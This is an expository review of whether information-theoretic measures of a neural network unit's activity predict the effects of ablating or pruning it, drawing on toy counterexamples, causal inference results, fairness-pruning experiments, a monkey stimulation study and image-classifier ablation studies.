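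Effects can also cancel without being summed. Ay and Polani give an example in which two units copy the same coin toss and the output is their exclusive-or. Since the copies always agree, the output is always 0, and the observational measure of its dependence on the toss gives 0 bits. But if someone holds one copy at a fixed value, the toss completely determines the output, and Ay and Polani's interventional measure gives 1 bit.

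The effect of removing one copy in this network depends on what replaces it. Zero ablation leaves the output equal to the other copy, with 1 bit about M. Resample ablation makes the output the exclusive-or of M and an independent toss. The output still carries 0 bits about M, as it did before the ablation, but half the outputs change from 0 to 1. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) uses a similar gate, in which one input is a faulty copy of the other, and removes a connection by feeding the gate an independent copy of the signal. It counts the connection as important because without it the gate would not output 0 for both values of the other input. So a removal can change the network's output without changing how much the output depends on M.

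### Information that two units hold jointly

In the exclusive-or pair, one unit holds an independent coin toss Z and the other holds M ⊕ Z. If the output is 1 when the two units differ and 0 otherwise, it equals M. A small network can compute this with two ReLU units, since ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) = |a − b| for unit values a and b.

If Z is set to zero, the output equals M ⊕ Z, which is independent of M, so the network loses the full bit. Mean ablation, which sets Z to 0.5, has the same result because 0.5 is equally far from both possible values of the other unit. Removing the other unit instead also loses the full bit. A researcher using the single-unit measures would therefore rule out two units that the network needs, while M-information flow is right in this case.

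But suppose the output layer reads only Z. The layer's recordings don't change, so both units still have an M-information flow of 1 bit. The output is now a coin toss independent of M, so no removal can lower its dependence on M. M-information flow detects information that a later unit could extract, whether or not any later unit does.

### A unit with no information that controls the flow of it

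Removing a unit that has no information about M can still have an effect, even when information is measured as M-information flow. Venkatesh and colleagues show this with a unit that acts as a gate.

Suppose one unit holds M and another holds W, which is independent of M and equally likely to be 0 or −2. The output is ReLU(M + W), which equals M when W is 0. When W is −2, the sum is negative for every value of M, so the output is 0.

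W has no M-information flow. The layer has only one other unit, so there are two conditioning sets to check. With the empty set, I(M;W) is zero because M and W are independent. With the other unit in the set, M is already known, so W adds no information about it.

The output is 1 only if M is 1 and the gate is open, which happens a quarter of the time. Its entropy is therefore ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) = 0.81 bits. When M is 0, the output is certain, and when M is 1, it is as uncertain as a coin toss, so its average entropy given M is 0.5 bits. The difference, 0.31 bits, is what the output reveals about M. Removing W has the following effects:

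| Value of W | Output if M = 0 | Output if M = 1 | I(M; output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (0 or −2) | 0 | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.31 bits |
| Zero ablation (0) | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Mean ablation (−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample ablation (random 0 or −2) | 0 | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.31 bits |

Zero ablation holds the gate open and more than triples the information. Mean ablation holds the gate shut, because M − 1 is never positive. Resample ablation doesn't change the amount of information, though it changes the output for a quarter of the inputs. None of these effects of removing the unit follows from its score of zero.

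The result of mean ablation also depends on a detail that doesn't affect the intact network's output. If the low value of W is −1.5 rather than −2, the gate still closes completely and the output still carries 0.31 bits about M. But the mean of W is now −0.75, so the ablated output is 0.25 when M is 1 and 0 when M is 0. Mean ablation therefore raises the information to 1 bit instead of destroying it.

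In the income network, the gate might be a unit that responds to age. If age were independent of sex in the data, the unit could carry no information about sex and still control whether a sex-related signal reached the prediction for a given person. A researcher who ruled out the unit based on recordings would miss a way to increase or reduce the bias.

### Networks that no recording can tell apart

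A better measure would avoid some of these faults, but the example with two copies leads to an argument against every observational measure.

Suppose again that A and B both equal M, in four networks that differ only in how the output uses them. The output copies A in the first network and B in the second. In the third and fourth, it applies a threshold to A + B, at 0.5 and 1.5 respectively.

| How the network computes its output | Output when A = B = 0 | Output when A = B = 1 | Bits lost if A is removed | Bits lost if B is removed |
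|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B > 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A + B > 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In all four networks, M, A, B and the output always equal one another while the network runs unchanged. Recordings of the four networks are therefore indistinguishable, and any quantity computed from them is the same for all four. But the networks cover every possible combination of removal effects, so no function of the recordings can predict all of the effects correctly. More data would not help, and neither would knowing the order of the layers, which is the same in all four networks.

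Venkatesh and colleagues discuss a related case from neuroscience, in which two nodes send the same information to a third. They point out that any analysis based on regression would give each sender a weight of one half, even if the receiver uses only one of them. They add that perhaps only an intervention can reveal which one it uses.

Ay and Polani make the same argument with a pair of networks in which two units copy a coin toss. In one, the output copies the first unit. In the other, it does so only while the two units agree, and if they ever disagreed, it would be random. They never do disagree, so the joint distribution of all the variables is the same in both networks. But if someone sets the units independently of each other, the first unit conveys 1 bit to the output in one network and only 0.31 bits in the other. (The figure matches the one for the gate because the arithmetic is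 the same: one value of the input fixes the output and the other leaves it to chance.)

The difficulty arises because the two networks differ only in how they respond to a combination of activations that never occurs in normal operation, and ablation produces that combination. Setting A to zero on an input for which M is 1 gives the output layer A = 0 and B = 1, which no recording contains. Ay and Polani note that probabilities under intervention are defined even for values that nobody observes, because they depend on the mechanism and not on the data.

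The argument is a small instance of a general result in causal inference, the causal hierarchy theorem. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) states that for any causal model that is correct on observational questions, there is a second model that matches it on those questions but differs on questions about interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes models that share a history but respond differently to interventions as finite, deterministic examples of the theorem. For the same reason, *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) holds that measuring causal influence between observed variables by the information they share requires interventional probabilities.

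By the theorem, drawing causal conclusions from observational data requires assumptions, and some assumptions are enough. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) mentions one such case. If all relationships are linear and each variable has its own independent noise that is not normally distributed, observational data alone determine the whole causal model. Trained networks do not meet these conditions, because their units apply nonlinear functions and a unit in a deterministic network has no noise of its own.

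With such noise, a researcher could tell all four networks apart from recordings alone, without intervening on any of them. Suppose that A and B each flipped to the wrong value in 1% of cases, independently of each other. They would then disagree in about 2% of recordings, or about 200 of 10,000. In those recordings, the output would match A in the network that copies A, match B in the network that copies B, always be 1 in the network with the lower threshold, and always be 0 in the network with the higher threshold.

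### What recordings do determine

The examples do not all fail for the same reason. M-information flow uses only M and the activations in one layer, and some of its errors occur because it leaves out the network's output, which is also available.

When the other units in the layer are on record, the distribution of the output under an ablation can sometimes be calculated with what causal inference calls back-door adjustment. For a unit A, a replacement value a, and the activations b of all the other units in its layer, the formula is

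p(y | do(A := a)) = Σ p(b) p(y | a, b),

where the sum runs over all values of b. In words, the researcher looks at recordings in which A happened to have the value a, notes how the output depended on the rest of the layer, and weights these results by how often each state of the rest of the layer occurs overall. Doing this separately for each value of M gives the output's dependence on M after the ablation. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) likewise notes that observational probabilities are enough to work out interventional ones in certain cases.

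The method requires each value of b to occur with a in the recordings. In the gate example, W = 0 occurs with both values of M, and the output equals M each time, so we can correctly predict from the recordings that zero ablation will raise the information to 1 bit. We can't predict the effect of mean ablation, because W is never −1. In the unread-unit example, all four combinations of A and B occur, and the output always follows B, so the recordings show that removing A will do nothing. The method fails for two exact copies because A = 0 never occurs with B = 1, and it fails for M and −M for the same reason.

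A large M-information flow with no effect therefore sometimes reflects a defect in the measure and sometimes a limit on what anyone could learn from observation alone. This distinction matters less in a layer with hundreds of units. The exact activations of all the other units seldom repeat, so the recordings hardly ever contain the comparison that the formula needs. A researcher then has to fit a model to fill the gaps, and the prediction is only as good as the model's estimates for combinations that did not occur.

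Recordings also set a limit on how much dependence can remain. A standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, says that computing on a signal can't add information about M to it. After an ablation, the output depends on M only through the units that are left in the layer, assuming that no connection bypasses the layer. Those units have the same activations as before. So the output's information about M after the removal can't exceed I(M; rest), the information that the remaining units jointly hold, and the loss is at least

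I(M; output) − I(M; rest).

In the exclusive-or pair, the remaining unit holds no information, so the loss must be the full bit, whatever the replacement value. The effect can therefore be inferred from the information in that case. With two copies, the remaining unit holds 1 bit, so the guaranteed loss is zero, but the four networks show that the actual loss can be anything from zero to the full bit. In the gate example, removing W leaves a unit that holds 1 bit, so the output could carry anything from 0 to 1 bit, and mean ablation and zero ablation produce the two extremes.

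A related guarantee holds for M-information flow. If a researcher removes every unit in a layer that has any M-information flow, the output can no longer depend on M. By the chain rule, the information about M in the remaining units is a sum with one term per unit. Each term is a mutual information conditional on other units in the layer, and it is zero because that unit has no M-information flow.

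Both guarantees are weak in practice. If almost every unit in a layer correlates slightly with sex, removing all of them means removing almost the whole layer. In a wide layer, the units that remain after a single removal usually hold nearly as much information about M as the full layer did, so the guaranteed loss is at or near zero. Estimation is also a problem, because a safe limit on what can remain requires an upper bound on I(M; rest), and a probe gives a lower bound.

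### Do trained networks behave like the counterexamples?

The argument from identical recordings shows that observation alone is not enough, but a researcher studying an artificial network can also use its weights. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* names detailed knowledge of a system's causal links and rules as an alternative to inferring effects from observed probabilities, and in an artificial network that knowledge is complete. Anyone with the weights can distinguish the four networks by inspecting them, or calculate the effect of any removal exactly by running the network with the unit ablated.

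This reply is right, and it supports measures that combine activations with weights or with test interventions, but it does not help when only recordings are available. That is nearly the case in a brain, where the wiring is often uncertain and some parts go unrecorded. Venkatesh and colleagues describe a system in which the recorded signals are Z and M ⊕ Z, and an unrecorded node also transmits information about M. The recorded signals are enough to explain an output of M, so nothing appears to be missing. But if the receiver relies on the hidden node, destroying that node's connection would change the output, and they think observation alone would probably never reveal this.

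Another reply, which has some mathematical support, is that counterexamples exist but are uncommon. Many methods in causal inference assume faithfulness, which roughly means that variables that look independent are not connected by causal paths that cancel. Ibeling and Icard cite a well-known result that, for any fixed causal graph, violations of faithfulness have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution would produce a violation with probability zero. In the network with M and −M, for example, the output does not depend on M only if the two outgoing weights are exactly equal.

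Approximate cancellation can cause almost as much trouble as exact cancellation. Let the output be A + 0.99B plus a contribution from other units that is independent of M and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. With A = M and B = −M, the two values of M shift the output by only 0.01, a tenth of a standard deviation, so the output carries about 0.002 bits of information about M. Nobody would notice that in a finite set of recordings. Without B, the shift is 1, or ten standard deviations, and the output carries almost the full bit. Training also does not draw weights at random. If something in the training process rewards an output that does not depend on M, training may produce weights that nearly cancel.

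Other counterexamples do not need such a coincidence. Two copies can replace each other at any threshold from 0 to just below 1, and both are needed at any threshold from 1 to just below 2. The gate closes completely whenever the low value of W is −1 or less. The two copies must always agree, however, and such exact agreement is probably rare. Units in a trained network are more likely to overlap than to match, and where they differ, the recordings contain at least some evidence about which one the output follows.

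Approximate redundancy, however, seems common. Amjad and colleagues say that most networks used in practice have far more parameters than they need, so removing a single unit often has a negligible effect. Of the four premises, the one about other units supplying the same information is therefore probably the most likely to fail in a trained network. It is harder to guess how often the others fail. Training on income labels tends to make the output layer use units that help predict income, so a unit with a lot of information about income is less likely to go unused. It doesn't have this effect for information about sex, except where sex and income are correlated.

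Toy networks can't settle whether a unit's measured information predicts the effect of removing it, because the answer depends on which weights training produces. Venkatesh and colleagues argue that a theoretical guarantee would be hard to give, citing their counterexamples and the general result from causal inference. They therefore trained networks, measured the information flows, and pruned the connections one at a time to observe the effects.

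## Tests of information flow against pruning in small networks

Venkatesh and colleagues suggested in their paper on computational systems that information flow might guide the pruning of trained networks, and they tested this in a 2021 study. In each network they measured M-information flow, which is the most information a unit adds about a target variable M, given any subset of the other units in its layer. They measured it for the true label ("accuracy flow") and for a protected attribute, such as sex ("bias flow"). Then they pruned connections and units and compared the effects with the measurements.

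### The data and the networks

In all three of their datasets, the label and the protected attribute each have two values, which are about equally common.

The researchers generated synthetic data, so they knew where the bias came from. The protected attribute is 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss. The label depends on two random quantities that the network never receives, with some added chance. Two of the network's three features each hold the first quantity multiplied by the attribute, plus noise, so they help predict the label only when the attribute is 1. The third feature holds the second quantity plus noise and is equally useful for both groups. The sample has 2,500 examples of each combination of label and attribute, so the label is independent of the attribute, and a perfect classifier would have no bias. The measured flows matched this design, with the largest bias flows coming from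 the two biased features and the largest accuracy flows from the unbiased one.

The census data are the first section's skewed sample of 10,600 people, in which men are twice as likely as women to have a high income.

For a larger test, the researchers used four digits from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals. The network had to tell 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, and the protected attribute was whether the digit was odd or even. The training set had twice as many 9s as 4s and twice as many 8s as 5s, the same skew as in the census sample. If a network classified every digit correctly, someone who saw only its predictions could guess odd or even correctly two times in three. The trained networks classified about 98% of digits correctly, and guessing odd or even from their predictions was right about 65% of the time.

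The networks for the synthetic data and one version of the census data had the same design as the income network in the first section, with three inputs, three hidden units and two outputs. A larger census network also received the person's occupation and class of employer, and had two hidden layers of three units. The digit network had five hidden layers of six units. The researchers trained 100 networks of each kind on the same data, each starting from different random weights.

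### Removing one connection at a time

A connection's score was the flow of the unit it leaves, multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. To test whether the score predicts the effect of removal, Venkatesh and colleagues set one connection's weight to zero, kept all the others intact, and recorded the change in accuracy and in bias. They did this for every connection they had scored, and pooled the results from the 100 networks. These are the correlations between the score and the change:

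| Network | Target variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Label | −0.35 | −0.20 | | | |
| Synthetic | Attribute | −0.47 | −0.03 | | | |
| Census, small | Label | −0.77 | −0.11 | | | |
| Census, small | Attribute | −0.52 | −0.18 | | | |
| Census, larger | Label | −0.57 | −0.51 | −0.04 | | |
| Census, larger | Attribute | −0.62 | −0.48 | −0.10 | | |
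| Digits | Label | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Digits | Attribute | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.12 |

Layer 1 consists of the connections leaving the inputs, except in the digit networks, where it consists of those leaving the first hidden layer because the analysis omitted the input pixels.

The change in accuracy or bias is the value after pruning minus the value before, so a loss is a negative number. A negative correlation between score and change therefore means that the score worked as a predictor, because pruning connections with higher scores caused larger losses. A positive correlation means that pruning connections with higher scores caused smaller losses, or even gains.

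The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in the effects that a straight-line fit to the scores explains. This share is 59% for accuracy in the first layer of the small census networks, and 12% to 38% for the other first-layer correlations on the synthetic and census data. It is at most 4% in the final layers and in every layer of the digit networks.

Many of the weak correlations are statistically significant because there are so many connections. The six final-layer connections in each of 100 small census networks give 600 data points, so a correlation of −0.11 has a p-value of 0.007, although it explains only about 1% of the variance. The p-values are probably too small, because the calculation treats all connections as independent even though connections that leave the same unit share its flow.

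Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the weak results in the final layer to its two output units, one for each class. Pruning one connection there affects only one output, and the other still provides the same information. This explains why the effects are small but does not fully explain the low correlations. Suppose each hidden unit has equal and opposite weights to the two outputs. Pruning one connection then halves the unit's contribution to the difference between the outputs, which determines the prediction. Halving all the effects would make the fitted line flatter but leave the correlation unchanged.

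The score may also miss part of the effect of pruning, because it uses only one weight and the effect depends on the unit's weights to both outputs. If these weights are equal, the unit changes both outputs by the same amount and does not affect the prediction. Pruning one of the connections makes the unit start to affect it.

In the digit networks, the score barely predicted the effect of removing a single connection. The researchers suggest that one connection rarely matters much in a network of that size. It may also have mattered that they used the faster estimate based on correlations, which misses nonlinear relationships, and left out the input connections, which had given the strongest results in the small networks. But correlations were still about −0.5 in the second layer of the larger census network, which also connects hidden units to each other.

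### How much of the result comes from the weights

Pruning a connection with zero weight has no effect, and the possible effect grows with the absolute weight. The weight alone might therefore predict the effect of pruning fairly well, even if the flow contributed nothing. A test of this would rank the connections by absolute weight and check whether multiplying the weight by the flow improves the prediction. Venkatesh and colleagues report no such baseline.

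Its absence matters most for the strongest result. First-layer connections start at the inputs, and all 100 census networks received the same data, so the flows of education, working hours and age were the same in every network, apart from small random differences in the estimation. The 900 scores behind the correlation of −0.77 are three flow values multiplied by 900 different weights. Most of the differences in score between connections from the same input come from the weights, and the flows can only help to compare one input with another. Even then, the weights may already reflect much of the difference between inputs, since training tends to increase the weights on useful inputs.

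The second layer of the larger census network is better evidence, because its connections start at hidden units, whose flows vary from network to network. But these scores also include the weights, so we still can't tell from the correlations of about −0.5 how much the flows contributed. A comparison using only the weights would be quick to run, since the code is public and the analysis of the small census networks took less than an hour and a half.

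A researcher who wants to edit one network has to choose among that network's connections, but the pooled correlation also reflects differences between networks. For example, some networks may have larger weights overall and react more strongly to any pruning. The correlation within a typical network could therefore be higher or lower than the pooled correlation.

### Gradual pruning with two flows

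Units that carry information about sex may also carry information the network needs to predict income, so pruning them could reduce accuracy as well as bias. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore ranked units by the ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow. For connections, they multiplied this ratio by the absolute weight, and they scored each path from an input to an output by its lowest connection score.

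They then selected a few of the top units, connections or paths and multiplied the corresponding weights by a factor that decreased gradually from 1 to 0. Each ranking therefore gave a curve of accuracy against bias. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the ratio reversed, so that units with high accuracy flow and low bias flow came first. They did not retrain the networks.

On the synthetic data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points on average, while accuracy fell by 2 points. Bias here is how accurately someone could guess the attribute from the prediction, so 50% means no bias. For example, a fall from 65% to 55% would lower the information about the attribute from at least 0.066 bits to as little as 0.007 bits.

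This five-to-one ratio is partly due to the data. In the synthetic sample the label is independent of the attribute, so a network could in principle lose all its bias without making more errors. This is impossible with the digits. To lower the guessing accuracy by 10 points, the network has to change at least 10% of its predictions. If it was right 98% of the time, the changes could correct at most 2% of its predictions, and at least another 8% would go from right to wrong. Accuracy would therefore fall by at least 6 points, whichever units the researcher pruned.

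With the reversed ratio, the result on the synthetic data was very different, with accuracy staying level for a while before it fell and bias increasing. The researchers suspect redundancy, meaning that when they weakened the connections most important for accuracy, other connections with more bias could still supply the label information. On the census data, the reversed ranking made accuracy fall quickly and raised bias only modestly. The digit networks showed the same general pattern as the smaller networks, although more units or connections had to be removed for a similar trade-off.

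Pruning whole units generally worked better than pruning single connections. In the larger census network, removing two units gave a better trade-off than removing six individual connections, even though two units also have six outgoing connections in total. The researchers conclude that weakening all of a unit's outgoing connections together is more robust than editing them one by one.

In the larger census network, they also multiplied the weights by negative numbers. The bias rose again when they did this to the units and connections with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow.

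### How far the results support a yes

Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that information flows can suggest targets for interventions. They add that the suggested interventions varied a lot in how well they worked, and that the method needs much more testing before anyone relies on it to make real systems fair.

The results for whole units are the best support for their answer. A unit's ratio is purely observational because it contains no outgoing weight, yet it still led to better trade-offs than the reversed ratio. However, the reversed ranking is a weak control. It puts the least suitable units first, so the original ranking can beat it by a wide margin while improving only modestly on chance. A random choice is a fairer comparison, but the researchers report one only for the small census network, with the correlation-based estimate of information. There the random curve lay between the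 other two, as one would expect if the ranking contains real information about the effects of removal. It remains unknown whether the ranking also beats a random choice in the digit networks.

The ranking worked for groups of connections in the digit networks even though the scores hardly predicted the effects of single connections. Averaging can produce this combination. In an invented example, pruning one connection changes the bias by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and a high score shifts the expected change by only 0.2, so the effect of a single connection is mostly chance. If the effects are independent and add up, pruning 16 high-scoring connections together increases the shift to 3.2 but the standard deviation only to 4. Averaging over 100 networks then reduces the standard deviation to 0.4, which makes the shift obvious.

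In a single network, however, the shift of 3.2 would still be smaller than a random part of 4, so pruning that group might well fail. The published curves have error bars of one standard error over 100 networks, and the standard deviation between networks is ten times as large. A neuroscientist who wants to stimulate a patient's reward circuit has only one circuit to work with, so the average over many circuits matters less to her than the chance of choosing a bad target in this one based on the measurements.

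The study provides less evidence about whether recordings can identify units whose removal would have little effect. It has no separate results for units or connections with near-zero flow, and a correlation over all connections can be strong even if removing a few connections with no flow has large effects.

### Other small networks

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a measure that also uses the network's output. Their relay information is the information that the true digit, the network's answer and a group of hidden units all share, given the activations of the remaining hidden units. Unlike M-information flow, it therefore excludes information that a unit holds but that never appears in the output.

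They trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 20 units. For comparison, they assembled another 20-unit network from ten small networks, each with two hidden units and each recognising a single digit. They knew in advance which units in this composite network served which digit, and relay information identified those units correctly. In both networks, disabling groups of units with more relay information did more damage.

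Some relationship between a group's information and the damage from removing it is unavoidable, because a larger group holds at least as much information as any smaller group within it, and removing more units usually does more harm. But Hintze and Adami found that relay information predicted the damage better than the number of units did. Their search for the important groups removes the least informative unit at each step, and they acknowledge that it can fail if two groups hold the same information. They do not expect this to be common, but Amjad and colleagues consider redundancy typical of large networks.

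*Information Flows Reveal Computational Mechanisms of RNNs in Contextual Decision-making* (Mahon and Venkatesh, 2023) reports the one further test of M-information flow. The test used a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself and so has a memory of earlier inputs. Mahon and Venkatesh trained the network on a task that Mante and colleagues had studied in monkeys in 2013. The subject sees moving coloured dots, and a cue indicates whether to report their colour or the direction of their motion. The task is a good test because the network needs only one of the two features in each trial but may hold information about both.

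Mahon and Venkatesh used the flows to show that individual units specialised and how the cue helped to select the response. They also report that the flows predicted how interventions changed the network's decisions. This agrees with the 2021 study and extends it to a different kind of network. However, the paper is a workshop poster, and its abstract gives no figure for the strength of the prediction. Venkatesh is also an author of both studies, so the result is not independent confirmation.

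### Predicting the effects of stimulation in monkeys

The 2021 study used artificial networks as a stand-in for a brain. Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question in real brains in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*. They implanted a grid of 96 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys and recorded activity while the animals sat awake in the dark. Then they stimulated one electrode at a time with weak pulses for 120 milliseconds and measured how much the activity at each other electrode changed from before to after the stimulation.

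The researchers' predictor was convergent cross-mapping, a method from dynamical systems theory. If site A influences site B, B's activity over time contains traces of A's, so A's activity should be reconstructable from B's recent history. If the influence runs only one way, reconstructing B from A should work less well. They used how accurately A could be reconstructed from B as a measure of A's influence on B.

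They compared this method with several measures of whether knowing A's past reduces uncertainty about B's future. One was transfer entropy, a form of conditional mutual information. The others were versions of Granger causality, which tests for this by fitting predictive models to the recordings.

In a simulated recurrent network of 103 units, the effect of stimulation had a correlation of 0.50 with the cross-mapping score and 0.32 with basic Granger causality. None of the other measures had a significant positive correlation. The reported p-values imply only about 85 pairs of units, which gives approximate 95% confidence intervals of 0.32 to 0.64 for cross-mapping and 0.11 to 0.50 for Granger causality. Because these intervals overlap, the simulation alone is weak evidence that cross-mapping predicts the effect of stimulation better than Granger causality does.

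The methods differed more clearly in the monkey data. Stimulation had larger effects at electrodes for which cross-mapping had found a significant influence. This relationship remained after the researchers removed the effect of distance, so it was not just due to nearby sites affecting each other more. None of the information-based measures distinguished affected from unaffected pairs in both animals. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues had expected Granger causality to fail, because its assumptions do not hold in a circuit with strong feedback, shared inputs and few recorded neurons.

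In this experiment, unlike in the pruning studies, the researchers added activity to a site instead of removing it, and they measured the effect on other sites, not on behaviour or on how behaviour depends on a target variable. They also did not test M-information flow. The result is still relevant to the general question because cross-mapping is also an observational measure. Recordings of a brain contained usable evidence about the effects of an intervention, but the standard information measures did not reliably detect it. Cross-mapping compares sites in pairs, so it may miss influences that depend on three or more sites together.

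### Larger networks

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the pruning result with M-information flow in a network much larger than the digit classifiers. One obstacle is the amount of computation the measure requires in wide layers.

The closest test in larger networks uses simpler measures. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) trained three standard image classifiers (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2) to sort photographs into 100 classes. Each unit in their study is a channel, the output of one convolutional filter. They estimated a channel's information about the task from the correlation between its average activation and the margin by which the network preferred the right class. To estimate whether the rest of the layer could replace a channel, they also measured how strongly the channel responds to variation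 in its input and how much its activations overlap with those of other channels in the layer.

Within a layer, a channel's information about the task was almost unrelated to the strength of its response to the input, with an average rank correlation of 0.012. When the researchers used different rankings to prune the networks to the same amount of computation, the measures of response and overlap predicted more reliably than the measures of task information which channels could be removed. The same held in tests on other image collections.

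This is expected if redundancy is the main reason a unit's information fails to predict the effect of removing it. The comparison does not rule out that M-information flow would do better, because Safaai and colleagues used a linear estimate for each channel and looked for jointly carried information mainly in pairs of channels. But M-information flow does not discount redundancy either, so it has no obvious advantage in that respect.

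Their results also suggest why the missing baseline in the 2021 study matters. In VGG-16, a large classifier, the size of a channel's weights was the best single predictor of whether the channel could be removed. Weight size may also explain much of the correlation in the small census networks.

*Fairness Pruning* (2026) is the closest counterpart to the income experiment in language models. It scores neurons by how much their activations change when a demographic attribute in the text changes, then zeroes up to 40 of them, about 0.03% of the neurons of that type. High-scoring neurons did affect the expression of bias, but the score did not indicate whether pruning them would increase or reduce it, because a neuron that responds strongly to the attribute may either amplify or suppress the bias. M-information flow has the same limitation, since mutual information has no sign. In the small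 networks, pruning the units with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow usually reduced the bias, but in a larger network with more units that counteract each other, the same ranking could select units that suppress it.

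## Selectivity and mutual information in image classifiers

Researchers had debated a simpler version of the question for three years before Venkatesh and colleagues pruned their small networks. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that a unit's information about an image's class poorly predicts how much damage removing the unit does. Two replies appeared within months. Both confirmed the basic finding but disputed what follows from it. One argued that Morcos and colleagues had examined the wrong kind of damage, and the other that they had compared the wrong units. In this dispute, the target variable M is the image's class, and the main measures are class selectivity and mutual information.

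### One unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues studied three classifiers: a small fully connected network for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the convolutional networks, a unit is the whole output of one filter. The researchers set units to zero one at a time, measured how much the loss on test images rose, and compared each increase with the unit's class selectivity.

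In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing others. Mutual information was slightly better than selectivity but still a poor predictor overall. It seemed to have some relationship with damage in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. In a summary for a wider audience, DeepMind (2018) concluded that individual neurons may be much less important than they seem.

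Some units do matter more than others, and engineers who prune networks already knew that the total size of a filter's weights is a fairly good guide to which ones. As a further check, Morcos and colleagues tested whether selectivity correlated with weight size, as it should if both were good guides. They found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network.

### Damage to particular classes

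Overall accuracy is an average over hundreds of classes, so it can hide large changes in individual classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, also zeroed one unit at a time, but recorded the change in accuracy for each class. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

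One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points, which is hard to detect from overall accuracy alone.

Removing other units in the bed unit's layer had similar effects. For more than half the units in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall pictures by 50 points. Yet no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

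Zhou and colleagues found, as Morcos and colleagues had, that removing more selective units did less overall damage. However, removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-hit class. The researchers also tested whether a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes could predict which class its removal would damage most. A simple classifier, fitted to units from three trained copies of AlexNet and tested on units from two others, named the right class 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

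The accuracy drop in the worst-hit class is partly chance, because it is the largest of several hundred drops. Suppose that removing a unit makes the network misclassify a random 2% of images it had classified correctly, and correct its answers on another random 2%, regardless of class. With the 200 test images per class that Zhou and colleagues had for Places, the worst-hit of the 365 classes would lose about 4 points. On ImageNet, with 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, it would lose about 9. So the drops of 15, 23 and 50 points on Places are real effects, but a 9-point drop on ImageNet may be chance.

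Zhou and colleagues controlled for the effect of chance on the worst-hit class. They mixed the units of a layer by a random rotation, zeroed one of the resulting combinations, and rotated back. Chance affects the worst-hit class in the same way as when a single unit is zeroed, but the damage was smaller. The individual units therefore specialise in particular classes.

In another experiment they removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced performance on a given class. Removing five units lowered performance on the class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. This shows that a network's ability to recognise a class can depend on a handful of units, but not that those units could have been found from recordings, since the researchers chose them by trying the removals.

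The reply is good, and part of its point is that the measured effect should match the measured information. For a unit that responds to beds, the natural target variable is whether the picture shows a bedroom, and the matching effect is the change in how well the network recognises bedrooms. A weak correlation is not surprising if the researcher measures information about one class but damage to average performance across 365 classes. But the reply does not explain why removing selective units did less overall damage than removing other units, rather than the same amount.

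### Removing units in order of their information

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, still measured the effect on overall accuracy, but they removed many units at once, in order of their measured information. They did this because a network can often lose any single unit with little effect on accuracy.

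They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing, in the same format as MNIST) and CIFAR-10. Their standard network for MNIST and FashionMNIST had two hidden layers of 100 units each. The CIFAR-10 networks had four hidden layers with between 250 and 1,000 units. Because a single training run could give a chance result, they trained 50 networks with different random starting weights for each setting on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and 35 for each setting on CIFAR-10.

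For each trained network, the procedure had four steps:

1. Run the network on validation images, which it did not see in training, and sort each unit's activations into two bins.
2. Calculate each unit's entropy, its mutual information with the class, and its KL selectivity (how sharply the unit singles out its best class).
3. Rank the units by one of these measures.
4. Set the lowest-ranked units to zero, a few more each time, and measure accuracy on the test images. Repeat from the top of the ranking, and again in random order.

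If a measure predicts damage, removing the lowest-ranked units first should leave the network more accurate than removing the same number at random, and removing the highest-ranked first should leave it less accurate. Amjad and colleagues report the average difference in accuracy between ranked and random removal, in percentage points.

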